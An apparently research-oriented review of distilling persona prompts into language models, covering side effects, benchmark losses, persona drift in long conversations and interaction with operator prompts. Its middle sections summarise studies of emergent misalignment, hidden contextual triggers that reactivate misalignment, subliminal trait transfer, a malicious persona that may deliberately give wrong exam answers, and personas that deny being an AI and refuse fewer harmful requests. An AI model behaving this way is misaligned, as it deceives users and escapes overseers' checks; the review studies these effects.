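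The researchers suggest that GLM may associate certain traits with one another, and that the student may do the same when it writes its self-reflections. The Big Five traits are partly correlated in people, so the text that models learn from probably links them too. If GLM becomes calmer whenever its prompt asks it to be agreeable, a student that does the same has copied its teacher correctly. Scoring GLM, or a prompted Llama, on all five traits would show whether the prompted model also links them.

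Some side effects were counterintuitive. Lowering agreeableness made Llama more willing to carry out harmful requests, even though the constitution's definition of agreeableness includes compliance. The definition also includes altruism, which may have mattered more. Raising agreeableness made the model harder to trick into harmful answers, but it also refused more harmless requests.

To make a control adapter, the researchers ran the whole pipeline with a constitution that tells the assistant not to vary on any of the five traits. If the pipeline had no effects of its own, this adapter should have changed almost nothing. They tested how often Llama apologizes when a user wrongly objects to one of its answers. The control adapter changed that rate almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did.

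Without the control, a researcher would have attributed the extra apologies to agreeableness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model apologizes wrongly 20 percent of the time, the control model 35 percent and the agreeable model 38 percent. Then only 3 of the agreeable model's 18 extra percentage points come from its persona, and the other 15 come from the pipeline itself.

The cause is unclear. The control constitution may not be neutral, since an assistant that describes itself as middling in everything could come across as unsure of itself. The teacher's habits could also be the cause. The researchers found that adapters trained with DeepSeek V3.2 as the teacher behaved essentially the same, but they tested those adapters only on a personality questionnaire and a knowledge exam, not for mistaken apologies.

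The adapters' weights also suggest a shared change. The researchers turned each adapter into one long list of numbers and found the main directions along which the ten adapters and the original model differ. One direction separated the original model from all ten adapters. It accounted for the least variation of any direction, so the shared change is small compared with the differences between traits. When the researchers moved the adapters along this direction to try to improve them, the adapters lost their traits.

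To measure spillover in such a pipeline, a developer therefore also needs a control student, to find out what the pipeline does by itself, and the original model with the control constitution in its prompt. If the prompted model also apologizes too much, the constitution is the cause.

### Did the malicious persona damage the model?

Maiya and colleagues tested three of their personas on five multiple-choice benchmarks before and after training. WinoGrande asks what a pronoun refers to, and HellaSwag asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. The other three test knowledge. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

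| Persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.9 | 72.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Flourishing | 42.9 | 71.5 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| Loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Malicious | 34.1 | 68.8 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 53.9 |

The two benign personas can serve as an imperfect control. On MMLU they average 64.7, 2.7 points below the original model, and the malicious model scores another 10.8 points lower. On ARC Challenge the benign personas average 2.0 points below the original, and the malicious model is another 15.3 points lower. So most of the malicious model's loss comes from its persona, and only a little from the pipeline.

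The pipeline improved some scores in the other two models. Qwen 2.5 7B's WinoGrande score rose from 59.5 percent to between 67 and 70 percent with all three personas, and Gemma 3 4B's HellaSwag score rose from 50.1 percent to between 54 and 56 percent. A constitution about loving all living beings does not explain better pronoun resolution, and the malicious persona brought a similar gain.

If the malicious persona's losses are by design, as Maiya and colleagues suggest, T is also low and the student is a faithful copy. The losses were largest on tests of factual recall, which would fit this explanation.

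The other reading is that training damaged the model's knowledge, or taught it to answer wrongly where the prompted model would still answer correctly. An exam has no user to mislead, and the score depends only on the probabilities of the options, so a prompted Llama might play the saboteur in conversation and still give the correct option the highest probability. The table has no row for a prompted Llama, so it doesn't show which reading is right.

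A model's errors could help show whether it is hiding the right answer or has lost the knowledge. If it is hiding the answer, it should favor the most tempting wrong option, and its accuracy should recover when it is asked for its honest best answer. Neither should happen if the knowledge is gone. The malicious Llama still got 41.9 percent on ARC Challenge, where guessing among four options would give about 25 percent, so it was not sabotaging every question.

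*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* gives a hint about the missing row. It also tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, with five worked examples and the same kind of scoring. The model scored 68.4 with no persona and 46.3 with prompts that cast it as an expert in the subject or as a helpful assistant. If harmless prompts can lower Llama's score by 22 points, a prompt that asks for misleading answers could easily lower it by the 13.5 points the student lost, and might even lower it by more. In Qwen 2.5 7B, expert prompts lowered the score by 2.7 points, and the malicious student lost only 0.6.

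That comparison supports the faithful-copy reading, but the Llama figure looks odd. The same "helpful assistant" prompt lowered Llama's score from 77.3 to 21.8 percent on social science questions but only from 74.2 to 68.0 percent on miscellaneous ones. The 21.8 percent score is below chance, which suggests that the prompt disrupted how Llama handled the test format, for instance by making it favor one letter. A different prompt might not have this effect.

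### Expert personas and a gate

The expert-persona study tests a prompted model and a distilled one side by side. Its prompts describe an expert or a role, such as a mathematician, a writer or a safety monitor, and have less personality than the sarcastic or loving assistants of Maiya and colleagues. The prompts helped with tone, format and refusing harmful requests, but hurt tasks that depend on recalling facts. With a long safety-monitor prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 70.9 percent of attempts to trick it, compared with 53.2 percent without the prompt. Longer prompts brought larger gains in tone, format and refusals, and larger losses of accuracy.

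The researchers' system, PRISM, distills the persona but applies it only to some requests. It uses no outside data:

1. The model invents questions suited to each of 12 personas.
2. It answers each question twice, once with the persona prompt and once without.
3. It compares the two answers as a judge, then compares them again in the opposite order. The persona's answer wins only if the model picks it both times.
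4. An adapter learns to reproduce the winning answers without the prompt, using a KL objective. On the remaining questions, a penalty keeps the adapted model close to the original.
5. A small network, the gate, learns to predict from the question whether the persona's answer would have won.

When a user sends a message, the gate reads the model's internal state after the first layer and switches the adapter on or off for the whole reply. The adapter doesn't change the first layer, so the gate's input is the same whether the adapter is on or off.

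The double comparison in the third step replaced an earlier method in which the model scored each answer. Under that method, Mistral 7B rewarded its own longer answers. Its answers as the mathematician won 68% of the time, but when a separate judge scored Mistral on mathematics, the mathematician prompt lowered its score from 9.05 to 6.10 out of 10.

In the next table, the expert prompt is the persona that matches each category of question. The always-on adapter is fine-tuned and has no gate. Knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, quality is a judge's score out of 10 on a set of 80 conversations, and refusals are the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests.

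| Model and test | Original | Expert prompt | Always-on adapter | Gated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 71.7 | 69.0 | 67.4 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, quality | 7.56 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, refusals | 60.3 | 67.3 | 59.6 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 68.4 | 46.3 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, quality | 7.23 | 7.46 | 7.25 | 7.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals | 52.9 | 62.0 | 51.4 | 52.9 |
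| Mistral 7B, knowledge | 59.8 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B, quality | 8.74 | 7.16 | 8.90 | 8.99 |
| Mistral 7B, refusals | 85.5 | 87.4 | 84.3 | 87.0 |

In Qwen, the always-on adapter lost more knowledge than the prompt did and gained none of the extra refusals. The gap is widest on science and mathematics questions, where the expert prompt left accuracy at 68.3 percent and the adapter lowered it to 59.2. This looks like a real loss of ability, with S well below T, possibly because a single adapter had to absorb several personas. Qwen's average score on the same questions across all 12 prompts, most of which do not suit the question, was similar to the adapter's, at 57.9. The comparison is shaky, though, because the researchers write elsewhere that expert prompts hurt Qwen in all four subject areas, while this table shows no loss in two of them.

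Llama shows the reverse. The prompt lowered its knowledge score by 22 points and the adapter did not lower it at all, but the adapter also didn't reproduce any of the prompt's increase in refusals. An adapter that barely changed the model would produce the same results, so Llama's intact knowledge is weak evidence that distillation removes a prompt's side effects.

The gate protects knowledge mainly by keeping the adapter off. In Qwen, it switched the adapter on for about 6 percent of the knowledge questions and 73 to 78 percent of the harmful requests. In Llama, the gated model's refusal rates match the original model's to the decimal on all three sets, so the gate probably kept the adapter off for nearly all of those requests, even though the prompt would have helped with them. Two other models, fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning, barely used the adapter because the gate sent 97.6 and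 99.4 percent of their requests to the original model.

The gains in quality also call for some caution. A gate that chooses between two models can beat both only if it often picks the better one for the question. The researchers report that the gate was 68.8 percent accurate, while always guessing "off" would have been right for 53 percent of Qwen's 600 training questions. With 10 conversations per category, part of the 0.5-point gain for Llama could be noise.

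For a persona with a distinct personality, the gate would need a different target. PRISM bases its gate on whether the persona's answer is better, which makes sense for mathematics but not for sarcasm. To improve fidelity, a developer could instead train the gate to predict whether the prompted teacher would show the trait on this message. The gate would then stay closed for the grieving user if the teacher drops its jokes in that case. It would still make only one decision per reply, so if a user requested both a joke and a tax calculation, it could not turn the persona on for one and off for the other.

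### Why narrow training spreads

A persona prompt can limit a trait, but the student is trained only on the resulting answers, and many different changes to its weights would make those answers likely. If the answers are sarcastic about silly questions, training could make the student sarcastic about silly questions or contemptuous in general.

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of the broader change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

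Harmless training data can also have this effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned in some of its other answers, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. A persona prompt might include odd tastes like these to make a character memorable. A model with those tastes in its prompt would presumably just state them, although Tan and colleagues did not run that comparison.

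Inoculation prompting puts a description of an unwanted trait in the model's input during training, to keep the model from learning it, and removes the description afterward. In the simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples carried the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals but answered in English once the prompt was removed. When the prompt was about capital letters instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never wrote in capitals.

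Tan and colleagues attribute this to how surprising the answers are. If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, the Spanish answers cause little loss, so training does little to shift the weights toward Spanish. Prompts that did not describe the trait had no such effect. A prompt calling the model malicious and evil greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, but the model still wrote the insecure code.

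Context distillation does the opposite of inoculation, since the student trains without the prompt. In the notation of the first section, the two can be combined. Split the persona prompt into a part c₁ that the developer wants in the weights and a part c₂ that should stay out:

KL( P₀(y | c₁, c₂, x) ‖ P(y | c₂, x) )

The student sees c₂ during training and has to learn only what c₁ adds. If c₁ is empty, the student already matches the teacher exactly, so the loss is zero and nothing changes. The part c₂ could hold the current date or an instruction with unwelcome side effects. Tan and colleagues did not test this use, because they fine-tuned on fixed answers and did not distill personas. They also found that inoculating against Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn capital letters less well, so including an instruction in c₂ may also weaken what the student learns from c₁.

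Inoculation also hides a trait more than it removes it. Tan and colleagues brought the misalignment back with the system prompt "You write secure code", which is nearly the opposite of what the model had learned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect with other datasets, including one that taught a Hitler persona. The inoculated models passed the usual tests, but system prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt in form triggered the bad behavior, even when their content was harmless. The problem was smaller but did not disappear when the training answers came from the model itself, as in self-distillation.

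*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied bad behavior to an invented word that marks a quarantined setting. Every system prompt containing the word raised misalignment, often even when the prompt negated it. The same prompts did not have this effect on a model without the fine-tuning. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger that a close paraphrase can also activate.

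For a persona with conditional clauses, the most relevant experiment by Dubiński and colleagues uses recipes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which a fifth were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were normal. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they set the same questions at sea, it did:

| Question | Ordinary version | Sea version |
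|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Feeling bored on a road (fishing) trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The model had learned the condition, but it behaved maliciously in much broader ways whenever the condition seemed to hold. A persona that is sarcastic only about football might likewise become hostile in any conversation that mentions a stadium. A fidelity test on general questions would miss this, as it missed the misalignment in GPT-4o trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time under normal conditions, but 25 percent of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. A similar weakness remained after further training on up to 10,000 examples of good assistant behavior. To find such effects in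 a distilled student, a tester has to write new questions that share words, topics or formats with the distillation prompts, and put the same questions to the prompted teacher.

Subliminal learning, in which a student picks up its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers, shows that filtering the training answers does not always keep a trait out. Unlike in the other problems, the teacher does have the trait and the student copies it. This matters when a developer wants only part of the prompted teacher's behavior and deletes the answers that show the rest.

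How far the trait transfers depends on details of the training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of the adapter, which is the number of independent directions in which it can change each block of weights. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the effect was weak at low and high ranks and strongest in between, and it vanished when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

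Whether the persona appeared depended as much on the system prompt. In one experiment, a system prompt told the teacher that it loved wolves, and the student trained on the teacher's number lists under Qwen's default system prompt. Before training, the model named a wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers about favorite animals. After training at the best adapter rank, it named one in 50.4 percent of answers under the default prompt and 12.9 percent with no system prompt. Another student, trained under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, named a wolf in 97.9 percent of answers under that prompt and 0.9 percent under Qwen's default. Nief and colleagues could also remove most of the effect by switching the adapter off only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt.

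## Does a distilled persona hold longer than a prompted one?

In tests on small open models, a trained persona has outlasted a prompted one. In GPT-4.1, a much larger model, a two-sentence prompt produced a firmer persona than fine-tuning did. Researchers also define persistence differently. Some test whether a persona survives a long conversation, and others test whether it survives a request to drop it or an earlier reply in the ordinary assistant's voice.

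### Why a prompted persona fades

A persona prompt usually stays in the model's context for the whole conversation, even when the model drifts, but the prompt has less influence on each new reply.

The best-known explanation involves attention. Before writing a token, a model distributes attention over all the text so far. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tracked the share that goes to the system prompt:

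π(t) = Σ_{i ≤ |s|} α_{t,i}

Here α_{t,i} is the weight that token t gives to token i, and |s| is the length of the system prompt. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token prompt would get 20 percent of it after 1,000 tokens of text and 2 percent after 10,000. In the part of LLaMA2-7B that the researchers plotted, the share instead stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Messages from the other speaker seem to draw attention away from the prompt much more than the model's own writing does.

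Li and colleagues measured drift by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt. In every round, they swapped the latest message for a probe question and scored the answer with a short program. For a prompt that asks for replies in French, the program estimates the probability that the answer is in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow the other speaker's. Li and colleagues call attention decay a hypothesis about the cause, because they only observed it alongside drift. They have some evidence for it, since increasing the system prompt's share of attention made the model more stable, with less loss of performance than repeating the prompt.

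Newer models still drift from a prompted persona. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28. Repeating the whole persona prompt at three fixed points slowed the later decline by 35 percent but did not stop it. On average, the score rose by 0.8 points over the stretches where the researchers repeated the prompt and fell by 5.2 over the others. That fits the attention account, in which a prompt works well when it is recent and then loses influence.

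Some of the decline may not be drift. Judging by the fitted slopes, about 8 of the 20 lost points disappeared between turns 4 and 8. A student character who starts with the most distracted moments of the day may have fewer of them left to describe later, and the questionnaire can't distinguish that change of subject from the model losing the character.

How long a persona lasts also depends on the topic of conversation. *Persistent Personas?* had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The characters faded faster when the user asked for recipes or travel plans than when the user interviewed them about themselves. The longest conversation filled less than three-quarters of any model's context window, so the models had not run out of context. As the characters faded, the models' personality scores moved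 closer to the scores they had without a persona.

If a prompted model drifts back toward its default behavior, distillation should help, because it changes the default. The persona is then in the weights, which affect every token in the same way however long the conversation gets. However, the models that Li and colleagues tested lost their own instructions and also picked up the other speaker's. A student has no prompt to lose, but it still reads the conversation, so the other speaker's text could pull it out of character.

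### Distilled personas in longer conversations

Bhargava and colleagues ran the eight-round benchmark on student models with distilled prompts. The prompted models became less stable as the dialogue went on, while the students' scores stayed nearly constant. Scores also stayed constant, at a higher level, for students trained with prompt pursuit, which distills the same prompt repeatedly.

The benchmark's 100 prompts fall into five categories, only one of which concerns the model's character. The others cover the language of the reply, its format, multiple-choice answers and memorized facts. A student that still answers in French after eight rounds is still following an instruction, which may be easier than keeping a personality. Bhargava and colleagues also describe the students' stability as amplified, so some students may have followed the prompt more strictly than their teachers from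 the start.

The study that trained Big Five personality adapters for Llama 3.1 8B included a longer test of 15-turn conversations. The researchers tried to lower the model's openness, one of the five traits, with a system prompt, an adapter, or activation capping, which limits how far the model's internal state can move in a chosen direction. The system prompt lowered openness at first, but the score drifted back to the original model's level. With the adapter or capping, it stayed low for all 15 turns.

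This is the most direct evidence that a trained trait resists drift, but it covers one trait and 20 conversations per method. The researchers did not match the three methods for strength, so part of the adapter's advantage could come from lowering openness further than the prompt did at the start. The original model's openness also varied a lot between conversations, which makes small changes in the averages hard to interpret. Finally, the adapter was trained with the character-training pipeline, which is not pure context distillation.

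Fine-tuning on data that did not come from a prompted teacher has had a similar effect. In *Point of Order* (2025), models play the speakers in simulated civic debates, and a score measures how accurately each turn can be matched to its speaker. On one data set, accuracy for two models with only a prompt fell by 0.30 and 0.35 between the early and late turns. After fine-tuning, it rose by 0.16 and 0.11 over the same span. The researchers think the fine-tuned models became easier to recognize because the transcript looked more like their training data as it grew. If so, a student trained only on opening messages would not get the same benefit, because a long conversation would look less like its training data.

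In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reinforcement learning gave the most consistent personas at every dialogue length, while models trained with supervised or imitation-based methods tended to drift. Context distillation is also a form of imitation, so the students' curves, which were flat over 8 and 15 turns, may not stay flat over 50 or 100.

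### Telling the model to stop acting

Maiya and colleagues tested whether a persona survives a user who asks the model to drop it. They ran the test on all 11 personas in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B:

1. They collected in-character answers to 500 English prompts that they had not used in training. They did this with four methods: a system prompt, activation steering (adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state to push it toward a trait), the students after training on the teacher's answers only, and the fully trained students.
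2. They trained a persona classifier for each model on the answers from all four methods.
3. They ran all 500 prompts again eight times, each time adding a different instruction to stop acting. One of them tells the model to ignore any role-play and respond "in a natural, genuine way".
4. They measured how well the classifier could still identify the persona in the new answers.

Each classifier therefore trained on 22,000 answers, and each method produced 44,000 test answers per model. The score is F1, which combines two rates. For the sarcastic persona, these are the share of its answers that the classifier labels sarcastic and the share of answers labeled sarcastic that came from that persona. Random guessing among the 11 equally common personas would score about 0.09.

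Prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained models scored highest on average, and the fully trained ones did better than those that had learned only from the teacher's answers.

Training the classifier on all four methods was sensible, since training it on only one might have made it favor that method's style. But the classifier's training data included answers to the same 500 questions. A student that ignores the added instruction will produce text very close to that data, so its persona will be especially easy to identify.

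The instruction to stop acting also contradicts a prompted model's prompt, which tells it to play a character, and the model often obeys the instruction. Nothing in a distilled student's context describes sarcasm as a role, and after training it answers sarcastically by default. Maiya and colleagues designed the test with this difference in mind. They hypothesized that deeply learned traits replace the model's idea of what the assistant is like when it isn't role-playing. The result supports that hypothesis, but it gives little evidence about whether a student would keep its persona when a user asks specifically for less sarcasm.

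### One reply out of character

In a second test, the original model writes the first reply in its ordinary voice. The user then writes "Tell me more", and a trained student writes the next reply. The classifier tries to identify the persona from the student's reply. The table gives the F1 scores, averaged over the 11 personas.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
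| Teacher's answers only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Teacher's answers, then self-reflection and self-interaction | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A single plain reply in the context pulled some students back toward the ordinary assistant. Training on the self-reflections and self-interactions, together called introspective data, closed about 60 to 75 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

Maiya and colleagues did not report a prompted model's score on this test. A prompted model might do worse, as it did when users told it to stop acting, or better, because its instructions are still at the top of the context when it writes the second reply. The test therefore shows the value of the later training, but not whether a student recovers better than its teacher.

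Maiya and colleagues speculate that the introspective data could help by teaching the model details and quirks of the character that the constitution leaves out. The format may also matter, because each training example in the first stage was a single message with a single reply, while the conversations between two copies of the model ran for ten turns. Those conversations gave the student its first practice at staying in character in later turns, although the earlier turns were also in character.

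The model's name could matter too. In the first stage, the system prompt called the teacher ChatGLM. In the second, it used the student's own name, such as Llama, while the student wrote biographies and diary entries about itself. This may have tied the traits to the identity the model returns to when a user asks for its real self.

Some of the gain could also come from the extra training, since the second stage added about 8 million tokens per persona to the first stage's 6 million. To test this, a researcher could train a control group on another 8 million tokens of ordinary in-character answers and see whether its scores rise as much. Maiya and colleagues suggest related experiments that vary the amount, diversity and source of the introspective data.

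### A prompt that beat fine-tuning

Berczi and colleagues reached a different conclusion with GPT-4.1. Their Personascope tests put a model through 30 kinds of question, and an LLM judge scores the answers. The results go into two scores, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

- **Persona-Adoption Depth (PAD)** measures how firmly the model identifies as the character. It rises when the model introduces itself as the character, denies being an AI, doesn't admit to playing a role and keeps this up under pressure. One question asks the model to step out of any character and say who it is, "speaking as the language model you actually are".
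- **Value Drift (VD)** measures how far the persona changes the model's conduct, mainly toward harm. It rises when the model refuses fewer harmful requests or gives more misaligned answers. A model that plays Marie Curie can have a high PAD and a VD near zero.

They gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in four ways.

| Method | PAD | VD |
|---|---|---|
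| 32 examples in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that ties the persona to a tag in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When the researchers repeated the comparison with Stalin as the persona, the system prompt also matched or beat plain fine-tuning on every identity measure, although the fine-tuned model scored higher on a few measures of value drift.

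The result held in two checks. Rewording the system prompt left PAD between 0.91 and 0.99, as long as the prompt told the model to stay in character. The bare sentence "You are Lord Voldemort" gave a PAD of 0.85, still above the fine-tuned model's 0.72, but a VD of only 0.18. Using a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed each PAD score by at most 0.01. But the confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs, so another fine-tuned model might score well above or below 0.72.

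The wording of the test questions made a much bigger difference. One test asked the tag-dependent model to step out of character and describe itself, and scored whether it called the assistant a subordinate aide to the character. The score was 0.80 with a leading question and 0.00 with an open one. On two other measures, open wording lowered the scores from 0.94 to 0.55 and from 0.95 to 0.45. Berczi and colleagues use the open versions for all their main results. Other persona tests that ask models about themselves could have the same weakness, and a leading question could make either a student or its teacher look more committed to the persona than it is.

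The strength of a prompted persona also depends on the model. With the Voldemort system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B had a PAD of 0.96, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had only 0.35. Haiku rarely refused the questions about its identity and usually answered them as the ordinary assistant. Its prompted personas were shallow for all four characters in the study, including Marie Curie, so Voldemort being a villain can't be the only reason for the low score. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training probably suppresses other personas. If they are right, Haiku is an example of a trained persona resisting a prompted one.

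### Why the two results differ

A commenter under the post by Berczi and colleagues was skeptical of the finding about GPT-4.1. The commenter cited the break-character results of Maiya and colleagues and asked whether scale explained the difference, with a 70-billion-parameter model following system prompts much better than an 8-billion-parameter one. The two studies also differ in ways other than scale.

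| | Maiya and colleagues | Berczi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models with both prompted and trained personas | Three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | GPT-4.1 |
| Personas | 11 AI assistants, such as a sarcastic one | Voldemort and Stalin |
| Training data | A prompted teacher's answers, then the model's own writing about itself | Probably facts about the character |
| Sign that the persona holds | A classifier recognizes it in answers to ordinary questions | The model claims to be the character under pressure |
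| Firmer persona | Trained | Prompted |

The small models often dropped a prompted persona when a user told them to, while GPT-4.1 almost never did. Model size is a plausible reason, and Llama 3.3 70B's PAD of 0.96 is consistent with that explanation, but Haiku 4.5 shows that a model's other training can matter as much. Size also doesn't prevent drift. Leins and colleagues report that scores fell steeply in a group that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Neither study can settle the question alone, because Berczi and colleagues did not fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B and Maiya and colleagues trained nothing larger than 8 billion parameters.

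The training data might explain why fine-tuning did worse than the prompt in GPT-4.1. Model size can only explain why the prompt worked so well. The tag-dependent model learned from harmless facts about the character, marked with tags, and the plain one probably learned from similar facts without tags. That isn't context distillation, because no prompted model wrote the answers. A model trained on Voldemort's biography still has to infer that it should speak and think as Voldemort.

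In the T5 experiments by Choi and colleagues, distillation recovered at least three times as much of a persona prompt's effect as training on the persona's text did. A student trained on GPT-4.1's own answers under the Voldemort prompt might therefore come much closer to 0.99 than the fine-tuned model did. There appears to be no published test of this.

The kind of persona may affect how well a prompt holds. GPT-4.1's training data already included a great deal about Voldemort, so a short prompt could draw on that knowledge. The model has no such knowledge of a new character with ten hand-written traits. The Voldemort prompt also told the model to answer all later questions in character, which covers a request to step out of it. That instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt without it still beat fine-tuning on PAD.

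The two studies could also disagree about whether the same model has kept its persona. Suppose a user asks a sarcastic assistant who it really is, and it says it is an AI and makes a sarcastic remark about the question. The classifier would probably count this as staying in character, while PAD would count the admission against it. The reverse might happen with a model that insists it is Voldemort whenever someone asks but gives a plain recipe for shortbread. Berczi and colleagues found something like this in the version with 32 examples, which introduced itself as Voldemort and then gave a standard refusal when a user asked how to silence journalists.

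This difference matters most in long conversations. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models kept giving stable answers to direct questions about their persona while the persona faded from their ordinary replies. A direct question may make the model attend to the prompt again. A prompted model could therefore have a PAD near 1 after 50 turns and show hardly any of the character in its ordinary replies.

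For manner and personality in small models, the evidence favors training over prompting. For a famous character in a large model that accepts personas readily, a prompt gives at least as firm an identity as fine-tuning on facts. We don't yet know whether a prompt also beats context distillation. To find out, a researcher could distill the Voldemort prompt and a sarcastic-assistant prompt into the same large model, then run both studies' tests on the student and teacher at the first and fiftieth turns.

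### A student that outlasts its teacher

A student model that holds a persona longer than its prompted teacher is reproducing the teacher less faithfully, even if developers prefer the result. Suppose the teacher's humor score falls steadily from 4.0 at turn 1 to 2.0 at turn 30, while the student's stays at 3.6. The student is less funny than the teacher until about turn 7 and funnier after that. By turn 30 the gap is 1.6 points, four times as large as at turn 1. A test of first replies alone would find only the initial 0.4-point gap.

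The usual training data make this result more likely. Bhargava and colleagues collected the teacher's answers to single questions, when the prompt's influence is strongest, so the student has no examples of that influence fading. They count reduced prompt decay as one of the desirable ways a student can diverge from its teacher.

The right standard for the student depends on what the prompt was for. If the developer didn't intend the persona to fade, the student should match the teacher's first-turn behavior at every later turn. The developer could also use long conversations as distillation prompts and repeat the persona prompt just before each of the teacher's replies, so that the student learns from a teacher that has not drifted. If the aim is an exact copy, perhaps to study how a prompted model behaves, the distillation prompts should include long conversations without the repeated prompt.

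A student should keep some of its teacher's tendency to drop the persona. A user who asks a sarcastic assistant to be serious should get a serious answer, and a business that deploys the model may have good reasons to change its character. A version of the break-character test that measured fidelity would compare how often the teacher and the student drop the persona under each instruction.

Fading can also make a prompted model safer. In *Persistent Personas?*, models with a persona initially followed more harmful requests than the same models without one. Over 100 rounds, they refused more of these requests, and the gap narrowed. A student that copied the persona's early behavior and never faded could keep following more harmful requests throughout the conversation.

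## What happens when an operator adds instructions of its own?

An operator usually writes its own system prompt (c′), which may set a name, a tone and a list of permitted topics. A distilled student receives c′ with a persona already trained into its weights. So far, fidelity has meant that the student, with no prompt, matches the prompted teacher. That definition doesn't settle how the student should behave under c′, and there are two reasonable answers.

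On the combined reading, the student carries the persona prompt c in its weights, so it should behave as the original model would with both prompts in its context:

P(y | c′, x) ≈ P₀(y | c, c′, x)

On the replacement reading, the persona is only a default. Once an operator writes a prompt, the student should behave as the original model would with that prompt alone:

P(y | c′, x) ≈ P₀(y | c′, x)

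Each reading corresponds to a way of deploying a prompted model. Some developers keep their own prompt and add the operator's text below it, which is the combined case. Some open models have a default system prompt that applies only when the operator doesn't supply one, which is the replacement case. A developer who distills a prompt therefore has to know which arrangement the student should reproduce.

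### A humorous assistant at a bank

The readings differ for the humorous persona that Maiya and colleagues trained. Under its constitution, the assistant finds ways to add humor even to serious topics, teases gently and jokes about its own imperfections. Suppose a bank deploys a student with this persona under the prompt "You are Clara, the assistant of Harbour Bank. Use a formal tone." A customer complains that a cash machine has kept her card and that Clara has just given her the wrong phone number.

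With only the bank's prompt, the original model would apologize and give the right number. The reply is harder to predict with both prompts. The bank's instructions probably determine the assistant's name and most of its tone, but only the constitution covers how the assistant should treat its own mistakes.

| Part of the reply | Bank's instruction | Original model with both prompts | Original model with the bank's prompt |
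|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Clara | Clara | Clara |
| Tone | Formal | Mostly formal | Formal |
| Its own mistake | None | An apology with a dry joke about its memory | A plain apology |

In this invented case, the student model calls itself Clara under either reading, because the bank explicitly told it to. The expected behavior differs most on traits the bank's prompt doesn't mention. Checking only the name doesn't show which reading the model follows, so a tester also needs messages that bring out those traits.

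Measuring the result takes three scores. Let B′ be the original model's humor score with the bank's prompt, T′ its score with both prompts, and S′ the student's score with the bank's prompt. If these are 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6 out of 5, the formula of Choi and colleagues gives the share of the persona that carries over:

(S′ − B′) / (T′ − B′) = (2.6 − 1.0) / (1.8 − 1.0) = 2

The share is the persona's effect on replies under the bank's prompt, divided by the effect it would have if it were still a prompt. A share of 0 fits the replacement reading, a share of 1 fits the combined reading, and a share of 2 is unfaithful on either.

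The share could plausibly exceed 1. A model given both prompts has conflicting instructions and can give more weight to the bank's. The student's context contains only the bank's prompt, so there is no humor instruction for that prompt to override. The share could also fall below 0.5 if training tied the persona to the absence of a system prompt, much as the preference for wolves in the experiments by Nief and colleagues depended on which system prompt was present.

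### Giving the student its own prompt again

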